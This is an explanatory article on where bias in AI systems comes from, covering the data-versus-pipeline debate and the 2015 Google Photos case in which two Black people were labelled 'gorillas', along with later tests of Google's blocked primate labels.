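# Does AI bias come from training data or from any stage of development? The debate and the Google Photos "gorillas" case

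## What is bias in an AI system, and at what stages is a system built?

Bias in an artificial intelligence (AI) system usually means that the system systematically treats or depicts some group of people worse than others. Face-analysis software that performs much worse on dark-skinned women is a standard example. Another is Google Photos, a photo-storage app that in 2015 labelled pictures of two Black people "gorillas". Few researchers doubt that such failures are real, but they disagree about where in the making of a system the bias comes from. They disagree partly about the evidence and partly because "bias" has at least three meanings in the field.

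### Three meanings of "bias"

*Bias is a Math Problem, AI Bias is a Technical Problem* (2025) traces the word "bias" to the Old French *biais*, a slant, as when a tailor cuts cloth along the diagonal. The word did not originally imply prejudice, and Danks and London (2017), in *Algorithmic Bias in Autonomous Systems*, stay close to this older sense by defining bias as deviation from a standard. Standards can be statistical, moral or legal, so the same output can meet one standard and deviate from another.

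Most public discussion of bias uses the word in a moral sense. Batya Friedman and Helen Nissenbaum gave an early definition of this kind in 1996, calling computer systems biased if they "systematically and unfairly discriminate" against some people in favour of others. This excludes random errors that affect everyone alike and systematic differences that are fair. The standards bodies ISO and IEC leave fairness out, defining bias as a "systematic difference in the treatment of certain objects, people, or groups" (quoted in *A Review of Fairness and A Practical Guide*, 2024). By that definition, a bank's loan software is biased simply because it approves some applicants and refuses others. Hellström, Dignum and Bensch (2020), in *Bias in Machine Learning*, observe that refusing people with very low incomes is technically the same operation as refusing people of a certain ethnicity. The two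 are distinguished by a social judgement about which differences in treatment are acceptable.

In statistics, bias is the difference between an estimate's average value and the true value. *Fuck the Algorithm* (Stinson, 2022), a philosophy paper, illustrates this with a survey whose organisers pin the sign-up sheet near the top of a bulletin board, where tall people are more likely to sign it. If the average height is 210 cm in the sample and 170 cm in the population, the estimate is 40 cm too high. This error is not an injustice, but the same kind of skewed sampling can lead to one. For example, software trained on a collection of face photos that over-represents white men may work badly for everyone else.

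The third meaning, inductive bias, is the least familiar outside computer science. It means the assumptions any learning method needs in order to generalise from the examples it has to new cases. Suppose ten points on a graph lie close to a straight line. A line fits them well, but infinitely many wiggly curves pass through every point exactly, and most of those would predict an eleventh point badly. Preferring the line is an inductive bias. Hellström and colleagues explain that too weak a preference lets noise in the data shape the result (overfitting), while too strong a preference produces a model too simple to fit old or new data (underfitting).

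Inductive bias and statistical bias are related but different quantities. *How to Shift Bias* shows this for a learner that guesses a value of 0 or 1. When the learner's built-in preference is at full strength, its statistical bias is zero if the preference points to the right answer and 1, the maximum, if it points to the wrong one. With no built-in preference, a small statistical bias remains. Removing all inductive bias would therefore not make a system accurate, let alone fair. In *AI biases as asymmetries*, Waters and Honenberger (2025) argue that many biases in AI systems are benign, and that the useful question is which ones misrepresent the world, treat people unfairly or break the rules of a sound process.

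### Why people talk past each other

Jarrahi, Karami and colleagues (2026) show how widely uses of the word "bias" vary in *Navigating the muddy waters of bias in artificial intelligence research*. They collected 6,520 AI papers that mention bias and sorted the abstracts using topic modelling, a statistical method that groups texts by the words they share. They kept 18 topics after discarding unstable or irrelevant groups. In work on neural networks (programs built from many simple connected units), a "bias" is often an adjustable number inside a unit, which engineers tune to improve accuracy. In work on magnetic resonance imaging, the "bias field" is a smooth distortion that spoils the scan. Because they searched for the word, they were bound to find unrelated uses, so the results reflect differences in vocabulary more than disagreement over fairness.

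*Language (Technology) is Power* (Blodgett, Barocas and colleagues, 2020) provides the stronger evidence because it covers only work on social bias in language software, excluding papers on inductive bias and other technical senses of the word. It still found that the motivations in those 146 papers were often vague or inconsistent. Researchers used "racial bias" both for software that placed African American names closer to unpleasant words and for software that scored tweets with features of African-American English as more offensive. The first problem is how a system depicts people, while the second is how it treats people whose writing it scores, and a remedy for one may not help with the other.

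People also use the word "algorithm" in different senses. Stinson notes that some people use it to mean a piece of mathematics, which can hardly be prejudiced, while others mean a whole automated system in use, which plainly can be. One of Stinson's examples is alphabetical order. Toronto-area school boards used it to assign children to online classes in 2020, then fell behind in hiring teachers. Pupils whose surnames began with Z, most of them Chinese-Canadian, waited an extra two weeks for lessons. The complaint is about the system that used alphabetical order, so replying that the alphabet is not racist doesn't address it.

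Stinson also distinguishes where a bias arises from who is responsible for it. Arguments about where bias comes from often turn into arguments about whom to blame. But tracing a fault to a dataset does not show that the people who gathered the data were careless, and a model can be biased even if its programmers meant well.

### How an image classifier works

A classifier is a model that assigns one of a set of labels to an input, such as a photo. A computer stores a photo as a grid of numbers recording the colour of each point. The model is a mathematical function that turns those numbers into a score for each label, usually between 0 and 1. For a picture of a dog, a model with three labels might produce 0.7 for "dog", 0.2 for "cat" and 0.1 for "bicycle".

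Nobody writes down rules for what a dog looks like. Developers start from a large set of photos that already carry labels, and they adjust the function's internal numbers, called weights, until its scores agree with those labels as well as possible. The measure of disagreement is the loss. A common choice for classifiers is cross-entropy loss, which for one photo is:

loss = −ln(score for the correct label)

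With a score of 0.7 for "dog", the loss on the dog photo is about 0.36. A score of 0.1 would give a loss of about 2.30, and a score of 1 would give a loss of zero. Training is a search for the weights that minimize the average loss over all the training photos. The search covers only the kinds of function that the developers have allowed, which is one place where inductive bias enters. Developers can also use a different loss, such as the squared difference between the output and the label, and their choice can change which function the search ends on.

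A high score means that a photo resembles the training photos with that label in the ways that training made important. A score of 0.9 does not necessarily mean that the label is right nine times in ten, and a model with only three labels will divide its scores among those three even when none of them fits the photo.

That is one reason to set a threshold, the score above which a system acts on a prediction. If the threshold is 0.8, the app shows "dog" when that label scores 0.85 and shows nothing when it scores 0.7. Lowering the threshold gets more photos labelled but lets more mistakes through, and raising it does the reverse. Developers usually set the threshold by hand, and Hellström and colleagues warn that it can disadvantage groups with few examples in the data, because less data normally means less certain predictions.

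### The stages of building a photo-labelling app

A company that wants users to be able to search their photos by typing "beach" or "birthday" makes its first decisions before it has any data. *Taxonomizing and Measuring Representational Harms* (Katzman, Wang and colleagues, 2023) describes this task, image tagging, as picking out what is salient in a picture, usually for people to read. The company has to decide what counts as salient and write the list of labels. If the list includes objects from Christian festivals but not menorahs, the app will never find a menorah, however many pictures of them the company collects. The company also has to decide whether the app should label people at all.

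Next the company collects photos. It would like a sample of everything its users will photograph, but it may use an existing collection instead. *A Framework for Understanding Sources of Harm* (Suresh and Guttag, 2021) gives the example of ImageNet, a widely used set of 1.2 million labelled images. About 45% of them came from the United States, 1% from China and 2.1% from India.

The photos then need labels, usually from people, whose habits affect the labels they choose. One annotator may tag a religious group's wedding clothes as "wedding" and another as "costume". Whichever tag goes into the dataset counts as the correct answer when the loss is calculated.

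Before training, developers usually divide the dataset. In an example from Suresh and Guttag with 1,000 records, 600 go to training, 100 to validation and 300 to a final test. Developers may train several models with different designs and settings, compare them on the validation data and keep the one that does best on the measure they have chosen.

The team then tests the model on photos that were not used in training. High overall accuracy can hide poor accuracy for a small group. Suppose 50 of 1,000 test photos show members of a minority group, and the model is right on 30 of those 50 and on 931 of the other 950. Its overall accuracy is 96.1%, but it is wrong on 40% of the photos of the minority group. The team will notice this only if it measures accuracy for each group separately and the test set has enough photos of the smaller group to give a reliable result.

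After testing, the team sets its thresholds. It might use one for every label, or a stricter one for labels where a mistake would insult somebody. Once the team releases the app, the people who use it may differ from those in the training photos, and they may use it for something new. For example, a label meant for search might be read aloud to a blind user, who cannot check it against the picture.

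Use also produces new data. Users correct some labels and ignore others, and the company may feed their photos and corrections into the next round of training. People who gave up on the app because it worked badly for them contribute nothing to that round. Suresh and Guttag call the whole process cyclic because use can feed back into training. Researchers divide the process into different stages, and the exact number doesn't matter much. Stinson's simplified version has five (problem selection, data collection, algorithm design, model building and use).

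Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, go through a different kind of training. In pre-training, developers train a model to predict the next piece of text across a large body of general writing. In post-training, they train it further to shape how it answers. Unlike a classifier, which picks a label from a fixed list, the resulting model produces open-ended text. *The Gold in Bias* (2026) argues that this makes bias more visible in stories, images and context.

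### Two kinds of harm

Biased AI systems can cause allocative or representational harm. Allocative harm (some authors write "allocational") occurs when a system unfairly withholds a resource or opportunity, as when a bank's software refuses someone a loan because of their ethnicity. Representational harm occurs when a system, such as one that labels photos, demeans a group, stereotypes it or fails to recognise that it exists. Suresh and Guttag note that allocative harm gets more attention because it is easier to measure and more widely recognised as harm.

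Photo labelling mostly risks representational harm. Neither the label "gorilla" nor a photo of two friends is objectionable on its own, but Katzman and colleagues explain that putting them together is demeaning when the friends are Black, because of a long history of dehumanising Black people by likening them to gorillas. On this account, the harm also reaches beyond the people in the photo, since it concerns the standing of the whole group. Technically, the mistake is the same sort of error as confusing a dog with a cat, and the loss described above can penalise both equally.

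People disagree about where in this process bias arises. On the data view, bias in modern AI systems comes mainly from their training data. On the pipeline view, bias can arise at any stage, from choosing the task to using the finished system.

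## What happened in Google Photos in 2015, and what has Google done since?

Google released Photos as a stand-alone app in May 2015. According to PetaPixel's *Google's Photos App is Still Unable to Find Gorillas*, the app could classify and label the people, destinations and objects in a user's pictures. If someone had photographed several skyscrapers, the app would group the pictures in an album called "skyscrapers", and the user could also find them by searching for that word. Labels therefore affected both the automatic albums and search, and Google later had to deal with "gorillas" in both.

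### Alciné's discovery

Jacky Alciné, a 22-year-old freelance web developer in New York, found the error. WNYC's *Why Google 'Thought' This Black Woman Was a Gorilla* (2015) gives the account he told on public radio that autumn. On Sunday 28 June, he was on his computer when a friend's selfie appeared in Google Photos. As he scrolled through his pictures, he noticed that the app had started sorting them into categories. It had recognised his brother's graduation correctly, but it had labelled a series of photos of himself and a friend at a concert "gorilla".

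Alciné posted a screenshot on Twitter with the words "Google Photos, y'all fucked up. My friend's not a gorilla." Business Insider's *A major flaw in Google's algorithm allegedly tagged two black people's faces* shows his posts dated 29 June, and Rappler, a Philippine news site, gives the same date. The time zone probably explains the difference from 28 June, because eight on Sunday evening in New York was already Monday in Coordinated Universal Time. Some reports, including BBC's *Google apologises for Photos app's racist blunder*, described the two people pictured as a couple, but Alciné called the woman a friend.

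He posted several more times after the screenshot. In one post he asked what kind of sample images Google had collected to get such a result. In another he wrote that he understood how this sort of thing happens, that the problem was more about why, and that it showed who a company's target market was. He also reported that the app was doing this only with his photos of the two of them together.

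Alciné told WNYC that the word hurt, saying that "of all derogatory terms to use, that one came up." He said people have long used it to describe Black people, and he connected it with slavery, when, by his account, a supposed likeness to apes marked someone as fit for field work.

The comparison also has a history in scholarship. In *Image classification algorithms at Apple, Google still push racist tropes*, an article for the research and advocacy group AlgorithmWatch, Kayser-Bril recalls that 18th- and 19th-century writers such as Christoph Meiners and Louis Agassiz claimed that non-white people had a separate origin, in effect making them a different species. Believers in racial hierarchy generally considered non-white people closer to animals than white people were. Exhibitors in Europe put people on show behind fences or next to animals, and the last such event was in France in 1994.

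### Google's first response

Yonatan Zunger, then Google's chief architect of social, replied on Twitter within about two hours. He asked permission to examine the data in Alciné's account to find out what had gone wrong. He called the result "100% not OK" and high on his list of bugs one never wants to see, and he denied that it revealed anything about Google's target market. When Alciné reported that two photos still came up in searches for "gorilla" and "gorillas", Zunger passed this on to the team.

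In his next update, which Business Insider reproduces, Zunger wrote that the app should no longer be making albums, or "piles", of photos with that label. He said searches were mostly fixed but could still return photos in which the software had failed to detect a face, and that Google was working on that too. This implies that the first repair to the search relied on face detection.

For the longer term, Zunger named two lines of work. One was deciding which words to be careful about in photos of people, which depends on the language. The other was improving image recognition, including recognition of dark-skinned faces. He also mentioned that Google had once had a problem with people of all races being tagged as dogs.

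By Monday, Zunger had said that Google would stop using "gorillas" as a label, according to The Guardian Nigeria. WNYC reports that the company resolved the matter within 14 hours of Alciné's post. Google's formal apology came late on Wednesday 1 July, when a representative wrote to the news agency AFP that the company was "appalled and genuinely sorry", according to AFP's report in The Express Tribune, *Google apologises after photo app tags black couple as 'gorillas'* (2015). A spokeswoman also said there was still a lot of work to do on automatic image labelling.

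The photo-sharing site Flickr had similar trouble in 2015. WNYC reports that it received complaints about automatic tags that labeled people "animals" and concentration camps "jungle gyms".

### The Wired test of January 2018

Two and a half years later, the magazine Wired tested the fix, according to New York Magazine's *Google Removed Gorillas From Search to Fix Racist Algorithm* (2018). Wired ran 40,000 images containing animals through Google Photos and searched for the animals by name. The app did well on many animals, including pandas and poodles, but returned no results for "gorilla", "chimp", "chimpanzee" or "monkey".

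The app did find baboons, gibbons and marmosets, and Light Stalking's *Google Removes “Gorilla” Label from Image Identification Algorithm After Backlash* adds orangutans to the list. The app also found capuchin and colobus monkeys, as long as the search did not contain the word "monkey". This is good evidence that Google had blocked words, at least for monkeys, because leaving a word out of the search would not have helped if the software had been unable to recognise a colobus.

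A Google spokesperson confirmed to Wired that the company had blocked the terms, removing "gorilla" in 2015 after Alciné's posts. According to DIY Photography's *There, I fixed it*, the spokesperson said Google blocked "chimp", "chimpanzee" and "monkey" more recently. New York Magazine's less precise version ties all the blocked terms to the 2015 incident. If DIY Photography's version is right, the block had grown from one animal to several by January 2018. The spokesperson explained that image labelling was "still early and unfortunately it's nowhere near perfect".

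Wired also searched for "black man" and "black woman", which returned black-and-white photographs of people of the right gender, whatever their race. Trusted Reviews' *Google's fix for its 'racist' Photos app couldn't be clunkier* reports that "black person" had the same result and that only "afro" and "African" returned pictures of Black people.

These results are harder to interpret. Light Stalking took them as a sign that Google no longer offered searches by ethnicity, and the company may well have decided against sorting people by race. But the software may simply have treated "black" as a description of the photograph. Google's confirmation covered only words for apes and monkeys, so it does not show which explanation is right.

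### The New York Times test of May 2023

The New York Times ran a smaller test in May 2023 that covered more companies. Its reporters searched 44 images of people, animals and everyday objects in photo apps from Google, Apple, Amazon and Microsoft. According to PetaPixel, Google Photos found the right pictures for cats and kangaroos but nothing for gorillas. Searches for baboons, chimpanzees, orangutans and monkeys also returned nothing, although some of the photos showed primates.

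Set side by side, the two tests of Google Photos came out as follows:

| Search term | January 2018 (Wired) | May 2023 (New York Times) |
|---|---|---|
| Gorilla | Nothing found | Nothing found |
| Chimpanzee | Nothing found | Nothing found |
| Monkey | Nothing found | Nothing found |
| Baboon | Found | Nothing found |
| Orangutan | Found | Nothing found |
| Gibbon, marmoset | Found | No result reported |

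The searches suggest that Google had widened the block in the meantime, but they don't prove it on their own. Wired had tens of thousands of images to search, while the Times had 44, which can't have included many pictures of any one primate. The software could have missed a single baboon without being set to ignore baboons.

Google's statement is stronger evidence. Business2Community reports that Google spokesman Michael Marconi said the company had stopped the app from labelling anything as a monkey or ape, because the benefit "does not outweigh the risk of harm". Baboons are monkeys and orangutans are apes, so a rule that broad would have blocked results that Wired got in 2018. The block therefore very probably widened, but Google has not said when or published a list of the terms.

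Marconi also said Google had improved its technology by working with experts and diversifying its image datasets. But Alciné said, "I'm going to forever have no faith in this AI."

Apple Photos behaved much like Google Photos. It could find particular animals but not most primates, and its only results for "gorilla" were pictures containing the word, such as one of a roll of Gorilla Tape. Apple declined to comment, so a deliberate block can only be inferred from the pattern of results.

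That pattern went back to at least 2019. The blog post *Suggested searches in Apple Photos* (2019) reports that a search for "gorilla" in September 2019 returned nothing, even though the collection included photos of gorillas. A month later an iPhone owner wrote on Apple's support forum, in *Can't find monkeys in photos on my device* (2019), that "monkey" returned nothing while "animals" brought up all the animals, monkeys included. The phone had evidently recognised the monkeys as animals, but one user's report isn't enough to establish whether it could also identify them as monkeys.

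The Times got different results again from Microsoft and Amazon. Microsoft's OneDrive found nothing for any animal the reporters tried, so its failure to find gorillas does not show that race or caution was a factor. Amazon Photos returned results for every search, but they were too broad. A search for gorillas brought up almost every primate in the collection, prog.world's *Why Google and Apple Photo Search Can't Find Monkeys* reports.

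A later summary by Business2Community says that Apple, Amazon and Microsoft had all disabled the gorilla tag, which does not match what the reporters saw. The summary in the AI Incident Database's *Consumers relying on accurate image categorization* is closer to their findings. It says Google and Apple avoided labelling primates, Microsoft failed to identify any animals, and Amazon overgeneralised.

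### Other Google products

Google did not extend the block in Photos to all its products. 411scope's *Google ‘fixed’ its racist algorithm by removing gorillas from its image-labeling tech* (2018), a blog's copy of a report in The Verge, notes that the categories missing from Photos were still available in Google Assistant, the company's voice-operated helper, and in the Cloud Vision API. Google sells the Cloud Vision API to other companies, whose software can send it a picture and get back a list of labels.

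There is much less evidence about Google Lens, a tool that identifies what a phone's camera is pointing at. Gizmodo Australia mentions "censoring Lens" as an example of Silicon Valley fixing the source of public outrage and leaving the underlying system alone. This suggests that Google restricted Lens as well, but doesn't show which words were affected or how long the restriction lasted.

Google's Cloud Vision service drew similar complaints despite its open label list. Kayser-Bril reported that the iPhone of Roy A., a lawyer in Berlin, had filed pictures of Black people under "Animal". AlgorithmWatch took an image of dark-skinned characters that had received this label and made a slightly modified version with lighter skin. Apple's software labelled both versions "People" but only the darker one "Animals". AlgorithmWatch then ran both through Cloud Vision, which labelled only the darker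 version "Mammals", while other labels such as "Human Body" stayed much the same.

Humans are mammals, but Kayser-Bril found that Google's image search used the word "Mammals" only for animals. With other cartoon characters, darkening the skin was usually enough to make Google's service label the figure an animal. The comparison is clean because only the skin changes, but it used only a handful of images, and cartoons may not behave like photographs. Apple's labels were also erratic, and a white colleague of Kayser-Bril's said that her children had come up as "Animal" too. Tracy Frey, a director for responsible AI at Google, called the result unacceptable and said that several teams were investigating.

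During internal tests, the software in Google's Nest home-security cameras made a similar error, mistaking some Black people for animals. The Times revealed the incident in 2023, but prog.world retells its reporting rather loosely, so the details may not be exact. Google's own testers caught this mistake, whereas a user found the one in Photos in 2015.

### Photos search in 2025 and 2026

Search in Google Photos has changed a good deal since the Times ran its test. In May 2024, *Ask Photos* (Selier, 2024) announced a feature built on Gemini, Google's family of large language models. Users can ask it questions, such as what they ate on a trip to Barcelona, whereas the older search expects a word like "beach". Early access began in the United States that September, when Google also upgraded the ordinary search to handle descriptions in everyday language. Google said then that nearly half a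 billion people searched their photos every month.

In June 2025 Jamie Aspinall, a manager on the Photos team, wrote that the new Ask Photos feature "isn't where it needs to be" on speed, quality and user experience, and that Google had paused the rollout while it worked on these problems. Google then announced that it was building the best of the classic search into Ask Photos, because users had complained that simple searches such as "dogs" were slow and returned too few photos.

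The two kinds of search now overlap. According to Google's *Use Ask Photos for photos, information & assistance*, Ask Photos first shows a page of relevant results, which is usually enough for a simple search. For more complicated requests, Gemini models work in the background to narrow the results. The help page still calls the feature experimental.

Users can also search without Ask Photos. Ars Technica's *After complaints, Google will make it easier to disable gen AI search* (2026) reported in March that Google would add a toggle to bring back the classic search. In July, Mangalam's *Google Photos adds a quick toggle between AI and classic search* (2026) described a switch on the results page. A setting turns Ask Photos off altogether, and PhoneArena's *Gemini broke Google Photos search, and users aren't happy* explained where to find it.

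This makes the current state of the gorilla block hard to judge from older reports. Google might have carried the list of blocked words over to Ask Photos, kept it only in the classic search, or dropped it. A proper test would run the same primate searches in both modes on a photo collection known to contain the animals, and note the date. No such test has been published, and the latest public test of the block is from May 2023.

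Later evidence is weaker. Shah (2026), in *Google Photos users frustrated by new Gemini AI search feature*, reports complaints that Ask Photos struggles with simple tasks like finding a picture of a monkey at the zoo. A block would cause that problem, but users were also complaining that Ask Photos could not find text in their images, so the trouble with monkeys may be part of a more general weakness. Museum of Failure's *Google PHOTOS* states that the block was still in place nearly a decade later, but cites no test of its own.

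The most recent documented mistake of this type comes from Apple's app. In PetaPixel's *Dear Apple Photos* (2025), the photographer William Damien describes searching his iPhone for "dog" and finding, among pictures of his wife's late dog, a portrait of his Ghanaian grandmother, Anna. He had edited the black-and-white photograph to bring out her dark skin against her light clothing. The app mislabeled only this one of the several pictures of her in his library. Damien could find no way to correct the mistake, so the portrait would keep coming up under "dog" unless he deleted it.

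## Who says bias comes from the data, who says it comes from any stage, and how have views shifted?

The pipeline view is the older of the two. Researchers listed several sources of bias in computer systems in 1996, when few of those systems learned from data. The data view became more common later, as developers turned to deep learning, which trains large neural networks directly on raw inputs such as pixels. Since a public quarrel in June 2020, academic frameworks and official guidance have mostly followed the pipeline view, but many people who build AI systems still look for the cause in the data first.

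### Early accounts, 1996 to 2017

Batya Friedman and Helen Nissenbaum, who gave the early definition of biased computer systems, also sorted the causes of bias into three kinds. Preexisting bias comes from society, an institution or a designer's attitudes, and exists before the system does. Technical bias comes from the limits of the technology or from design decisions. Their example is software that queues aircraft for take-off in alphabetical order of airline, which always favours the same companies. Emergent bias appears only in use, when the users differ from those the designers had in mind or when society changes after the design is complete.

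Training data had no category of its own in this scheme. Most software of the period followed rules that people had written, so bias had to come from the rules, the equipment or the setting. Suresh and Guttag later matched preexisting bias to their category of historical bias, which covers cases where data reflect existing social stereotypes.

Twenty years later, data had become the main focus. In *Big Data's Disparate Impact*, an essay on American employment law, Barocas and Selbst (2016) wrote that "an algorithm is only as good as the data it works with". They described how software that learns from past hiring decisions can inherit the prejudices of the people who made them. It can also find a pattern that looks useful but is really an existing pattern of exclusion.

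Barocas and Selbst also traced bias to sources other than the data. Their account begins before any data exist, when an employer decides what makes a good employee. An employer who measures this by length of service may get a different shortlist from one who measures it by sales. They described the discrimination that results from data mining as an unintentional "emergent property of the algorithm's use".

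They care where the bias comes from because it matters in court. American law allows a hiring practice that disadvantages a protected group if the employer can show a business necessity, for example that the practice's results predict performance at work. Data mining is designed to find such predictions, so the law may allow it even when the predictions reflect past prejudice. They raised the subject with the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission at a meeting on 1 July 2015, in *Written Testimony of Solon Barocas*.

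Danks and London put training data first in a list of five sources in *Algorithmic Bias in Autonomous Systems*. They imagine a self-driving car meant for the whole United States but trained only in Pittsburgh, which could learn local driving customs instead of national ones. Their other four sources lie outside the data:

- **Focus:** the system uses information that the law or morality rules out for the decision at hand.
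- **Processing:** the learning method itself deviates from a statistical standard, often because developers want more reliable results from few examples.
- **Transfer context:** somebody uses the system outside its intended setting, as when a rural clinic adopts software designed for a research hospital.
- **Interpretation:** a user misreads the output, for instance by taking a score for uncertainty about someone's identity as the probability that the person is doing something wrong.

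These sources are harder to separate than the list suggests. Danks and London note that an American self-driving car would perform badly in Britain, where people drive on the left. If its makers intended it only for American roads, the fault lies in taking it to Britain, but if they intended it for the whole world, the fault lies in the training data. The car and its data are the same in both cases, so part of the argument about where a bias comes from is about what the makers intended.

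### LeCun and Gebru, June 2020

The argument became famous because of PULSE, a Duke University program that turns blurred pictures of faces into sharp ones. Given a pixelated photo of Barack Obama, it produced a picture of a white man. Andrey Kurenkov collected the resulting posts for The Gradient, an online magazine about AI. On 21 June 2020 Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning who was then Facebook's chief AI scientist, wrote on Twitter, "ML [machine learning] systems are biased when data is biased." He explained that PULSE relied on a network trained mainly on pictures of white people, and said that training exactly the same system on a dataset from Senegal would make everyone look African.

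Others at Facebook held similar views. Mike Schroepfer, the company's chief technology officer, had told the technology news site VentureBeat much the same thing just over a week earlier.

Timnit Gebru, who then co-led Google's team on AI ethics, objected the same day. She and Joy Buolamwini had documented the failures of face-analysis software on dark-skinned women, which people often cite as a textbook case of biased data. "You can't just reduce harms to dataset bias", she told LeCun, and she said researchers kept failing to listen to people from marginalised communities. She referred him to a tutorial that she and a colleague had given at a leading computer-vision conference. According to VentureBeat, the tutorial's message was that fairness involves society as well as datasets and mathematics.

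LeCun was explaining why a model produced certain pictures, while Gebru was talking about harm, which also depends on who uses a model and on whom.

LeCun gave a fuller argument on 22 June. He wrote that most systems seven years earlier had relied on hand-crafted features. A feature is a property that a system uses to make its prediction, such as the distance between a person's eyes. An engineer who chooses features that suit some faces better than others introduces a bias. Deep learning systems use general-purpose designs and learn their own features from raw inputs. LeCun reasoned that if the features come from the data, most of the bias must too. He was discussing bias in the everyday sense, not inductive bias. He added that choosing one standard type of network over another would not make a system intrinsically biased towards certain people.

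This argument is much better than the original sentence, because a network that starts from pixels contains no hand-written rule about noses or skin. But it shows only that one old source of bias has shrunk. Developers still choose the labels, the loss function and the thresholds, and a general-purpose design may learn common patterns more easily than rare ones.

Yoav Goldberg, who works on language processing, accepted LeCun's sentence but called it incomplete. He wrote that some systems are biased regardless of their data, that a completely unbiased dataset is practically impossible, and that systems had often amplified a small bias in their data. Dirk Hovy, another language researcher, also responded, mentioning a study he had just published in which data was only one of several common sources of bias.

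Maxim Raginsky, who studies machine learning theory, called LeCun's position "a bold assertion that needs proof". He pointed out that researchers increasingly explain learning as an interaction of architecture, data, training algorithm and loss, and that they cannot drop that explanation when the subject is bias.

Charles Isbell, then dean of computing at Georgia Tech, first asked whether it wasn't already common knowledge that learning algorithms have inductive biases beyond those in the data. In later posts, he wrote that blaming the data moves responsibility away from the designer, who then has less reason to examine the assumptions in the design. He granted that learned features might reduce the designer's own bias. But they leave finding perfect data as the only way to give the system knowledge of its subject, and he asked whether that was the best design choice.

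As a remedy, LeCun also suggested showing the network examples from each category equally often during training. Alex Rubinsteyn replied that this is an algorithmic choice too, and that data and algorithm are not easy to separate.

### How much disagreement was left

In a thread of 17 tweets, LeCun then denied having said that systems are biased *only* when data is biased. His point, he wrote, concerned PULSE. He listed five causes of societal bias in machine learning:

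1. the data, including how people collect and format it
2. the design of the features
3. the architecture of the model
4. the objective function, such as the loss
5. the way people deploy the system

He also accepted a colleague's point that developers who use somebody else's trained model to extract features will import its biases.

LeCun ended the thread by calling for rational, non-emotional discussion, and Gebru declined to continue. Several researchers accused him of lecturing an expert on her own subject and of criticising her tone instead of answering her. He said he had written for readers who knew less than she did. His defenders thought people had misread him and that he had stayed patient. Later that week he wrote that he admired Gebru's work, and Jerome Pesenti, Facebook's vice president of AI, apologised for how the conversation had escalated.

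By then the two sides largely agreed on the possible sources of bias. Four of LeCun's five causes lie outside the data, and most advocates of the pipeline view could have accepted his list. The two sides still disagreed about how much each cause contributes. LeCun had called data the primary source in modern systems, and nobody in the exchange produced a measurement that could confirm or refute this.

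LeCun and his critics also disagreed about how much responsibility researchers have for preventing bias. LeCun thought that engineers who build products needed to be more careful than researchers, because a biased product does more damage than a biased academic paper. His critics answered that engineers get their methods from researchers, so a flaw that researchers ignore will reach the products. This dispute is separate from the one over which source of bias is largest, because someone can believe that most bias comes from data and still expect researchers to check for it.

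### Six sources, then seven

Before the quarrel, Harini Suresh and John Guttag of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had already drawn up a more careful list of six sources of harm. In *A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning* (2019), they argued that the phrase "biased data" covers too many problems to help anyone solve them. In their 2021 version, they cite LeCun's post as the start of a heated debate. They object that the post treats data as a fixed object, cut off from the human choices that produced it, though they do not call the post false. They also added a seventh source, learning bias, which they credit to the computer scientist Sara Hooker.

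| Source | How the harm arises | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Historical bias | The data are accurate, but the world they record is unjust | Software that learns word meanings from news and web pages links "nurse" with women and "engineer" with men |
| Representation bias | The training sample has too few examples of some group | A classifier trained mostly on Western photos is worse at recognising a bridegroom in Pakistan or India |
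| Measurement bias | A recorded feature or label is a poor or uneven stand-in for the thing of interest | Arrests stand in for crime, although police watch minority communities more closely |
| Aggregation bias | One model serves groups for whom the same input means different things | A general language tool mistakes a local rapper's lyrics for aggression in young Chicagoans' tweets |
| Learning bias | A modelling choice widens performance gaps between groups | Making a model more compact costs most accuracy on rare kinds of example |
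| Evaluation bias | The test data or the metric leave out the people affected | Dark-skinned women made up only 7.4% and 4.4% of two common sets of test faces |
| Deployment bias | People use a system in a way or a setting its makers did not intend | A court uses a score for the risk of reoffending to help set the length of a sentence |

Historical bias is the hardest of these to fit into an argument about accuracy. In 2018, women ran 5% of the Fortune 500, a list of the largest American companies. An image search for "CEO" that returned 5% women would be accurate, but Suresh and Guttag ask whether search results should reflect that share. They leave the answer to the people affected, among others, and note that Google had changed its results to show more women.

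Representation bias can also occur when a dataset mirrors the population exactly. Pregnant people might make up 5% of adults aged 18 to 40, so a representative medical dataset would contain few of them to learn from, and a model trained on it could work badly for them.

In this framework, historical, representation and measurement bias arise while people produce the data, and the other four arise while people build, test and use the model. Someone who holds the data view could argue that two of those four also involve data, because evaluation bias is often a fault in the test dataset and aggregation bias might shrink if the data recorded more about each example's setting. Suresh and Guttag acknowledge that the categories overlap.

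The count also doesn't measure how often each source causes harm, so it cannot refute the claim that data is the main one. For image recognition, Suresh and Guttag expect representation and evaluation problems to be common, because large image collections come from the web and do not cover people, objects and places equally. This is fairly close to LeCun's position on PULSE. The framework is more useful for choosing a remedy, since collecting more examples can help with representation bias but does little about a label that measures the wrong thing.

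### Hooker's case against the impartial model

Learning bias is the addition that most directly challenges the view that bias comes from data. In *Moving Beyond "Algorithmic Bias is a Data Problem"* (April 2021), Hooker argued against what she called the "surprisingly sticky belief" that a model only reflects the bias in its dataset and adds no harm of its own.

Hooker's argument holds even if the data is biased. If two teams train models on the same skewed dataset and one model performs much worse for a minority, the data cannot explain the difference, so some design choice must have contributed. The choices Hooker discusses include how long to train a model and whether to use differential privacy, a technique that limits what a model can reveal about any individual in its training data. Both can affect accuracy for groups with few examples.

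She also doubts that repairing the data is as practical as it sounds. Developers can resample a dataset or give some examples more weight, but Hooker says they must know in advance which sensitive features cause the bias. They also need complete labels for those features and for anything that can stand in for them, as a postcode can for race. The makers of a photo app would have to record the skin colour of the people in their training photos before anything went wrong, and changing the design may be less of a burden.

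The essay is a strong reply to the view that models simply reflect their training data, but a more moderate data view could still be right. A training method that neglects groups with few examples does harm only when some groups have few examples, so a better-balanced dataset might remove the disparity without a change of method. How much this supports the data view depends on how often developers can obtain such a dataset, and on the results of experiments that hold the data fixed and vary only the method.

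### Standards and laws

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) adopted a broad version of the pipeline view within a year. NIST's *Towards a Standard for Identifying and Managing Bias in Artificial Intelligence* (2022) rejects the statistical meaning of bias as too narrow to convey all the risks. In a summary of the document, NIST names three categories of bias (systemic, statistical and human) and three problem areas (datasets, testing and evaluation, and human factors). It also acknowledges that nobody can eliminate the risk of bias.

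NIST's main recommendation was to look beyond the training data and the machine learning process to the social factors that influence how people develop technology. It thus included institutions, as well as stages of engineering, as possible sources of bias. Companies do not have to follow this guidance.

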